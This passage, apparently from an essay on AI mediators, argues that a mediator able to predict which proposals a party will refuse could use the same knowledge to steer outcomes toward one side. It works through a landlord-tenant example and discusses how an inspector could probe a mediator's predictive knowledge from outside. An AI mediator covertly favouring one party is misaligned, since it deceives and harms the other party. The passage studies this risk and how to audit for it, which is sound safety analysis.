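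Unfortunately, it wouldn't need any of them to do harm. Suppose the landlord would accept $1,400, and the tenant would accept $1,500 with a probability of 95% and $1,650 with a probability of 70%. A good mediator has to know roughly how likely the tenant is to refuse each figure, since a refusal could end the talks. If the mediator worked for the landlord, it could use the same two probabilities to work out that $1,650 is the better proposal, with an average gain of $175 instead of $95. So a mediator that knows which proposals are too greedy to succeed already has most of what it needs to propose unfairly.

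An outsider could use the method to copy a mediator's model. An environment with 20 states and 5 actions has 2,000 transitions. With 100 attempts per bet, finding where the agent switches takes about seven questions per transition, so recovering the whole model would take about 14,000. Real conversations have far too many states for this, but an inspector could use similar questions to estimate how well a mediator predicts refusals of a few important proposals, without access to its internal workings. Accurate predictions would show that the mediator has the knowledge for adversarial search over those proposals. Poor predictions would not show that it lacks this knowledge because, as Richens and colleagues note, an agent that knows its environment well can still choose badly.
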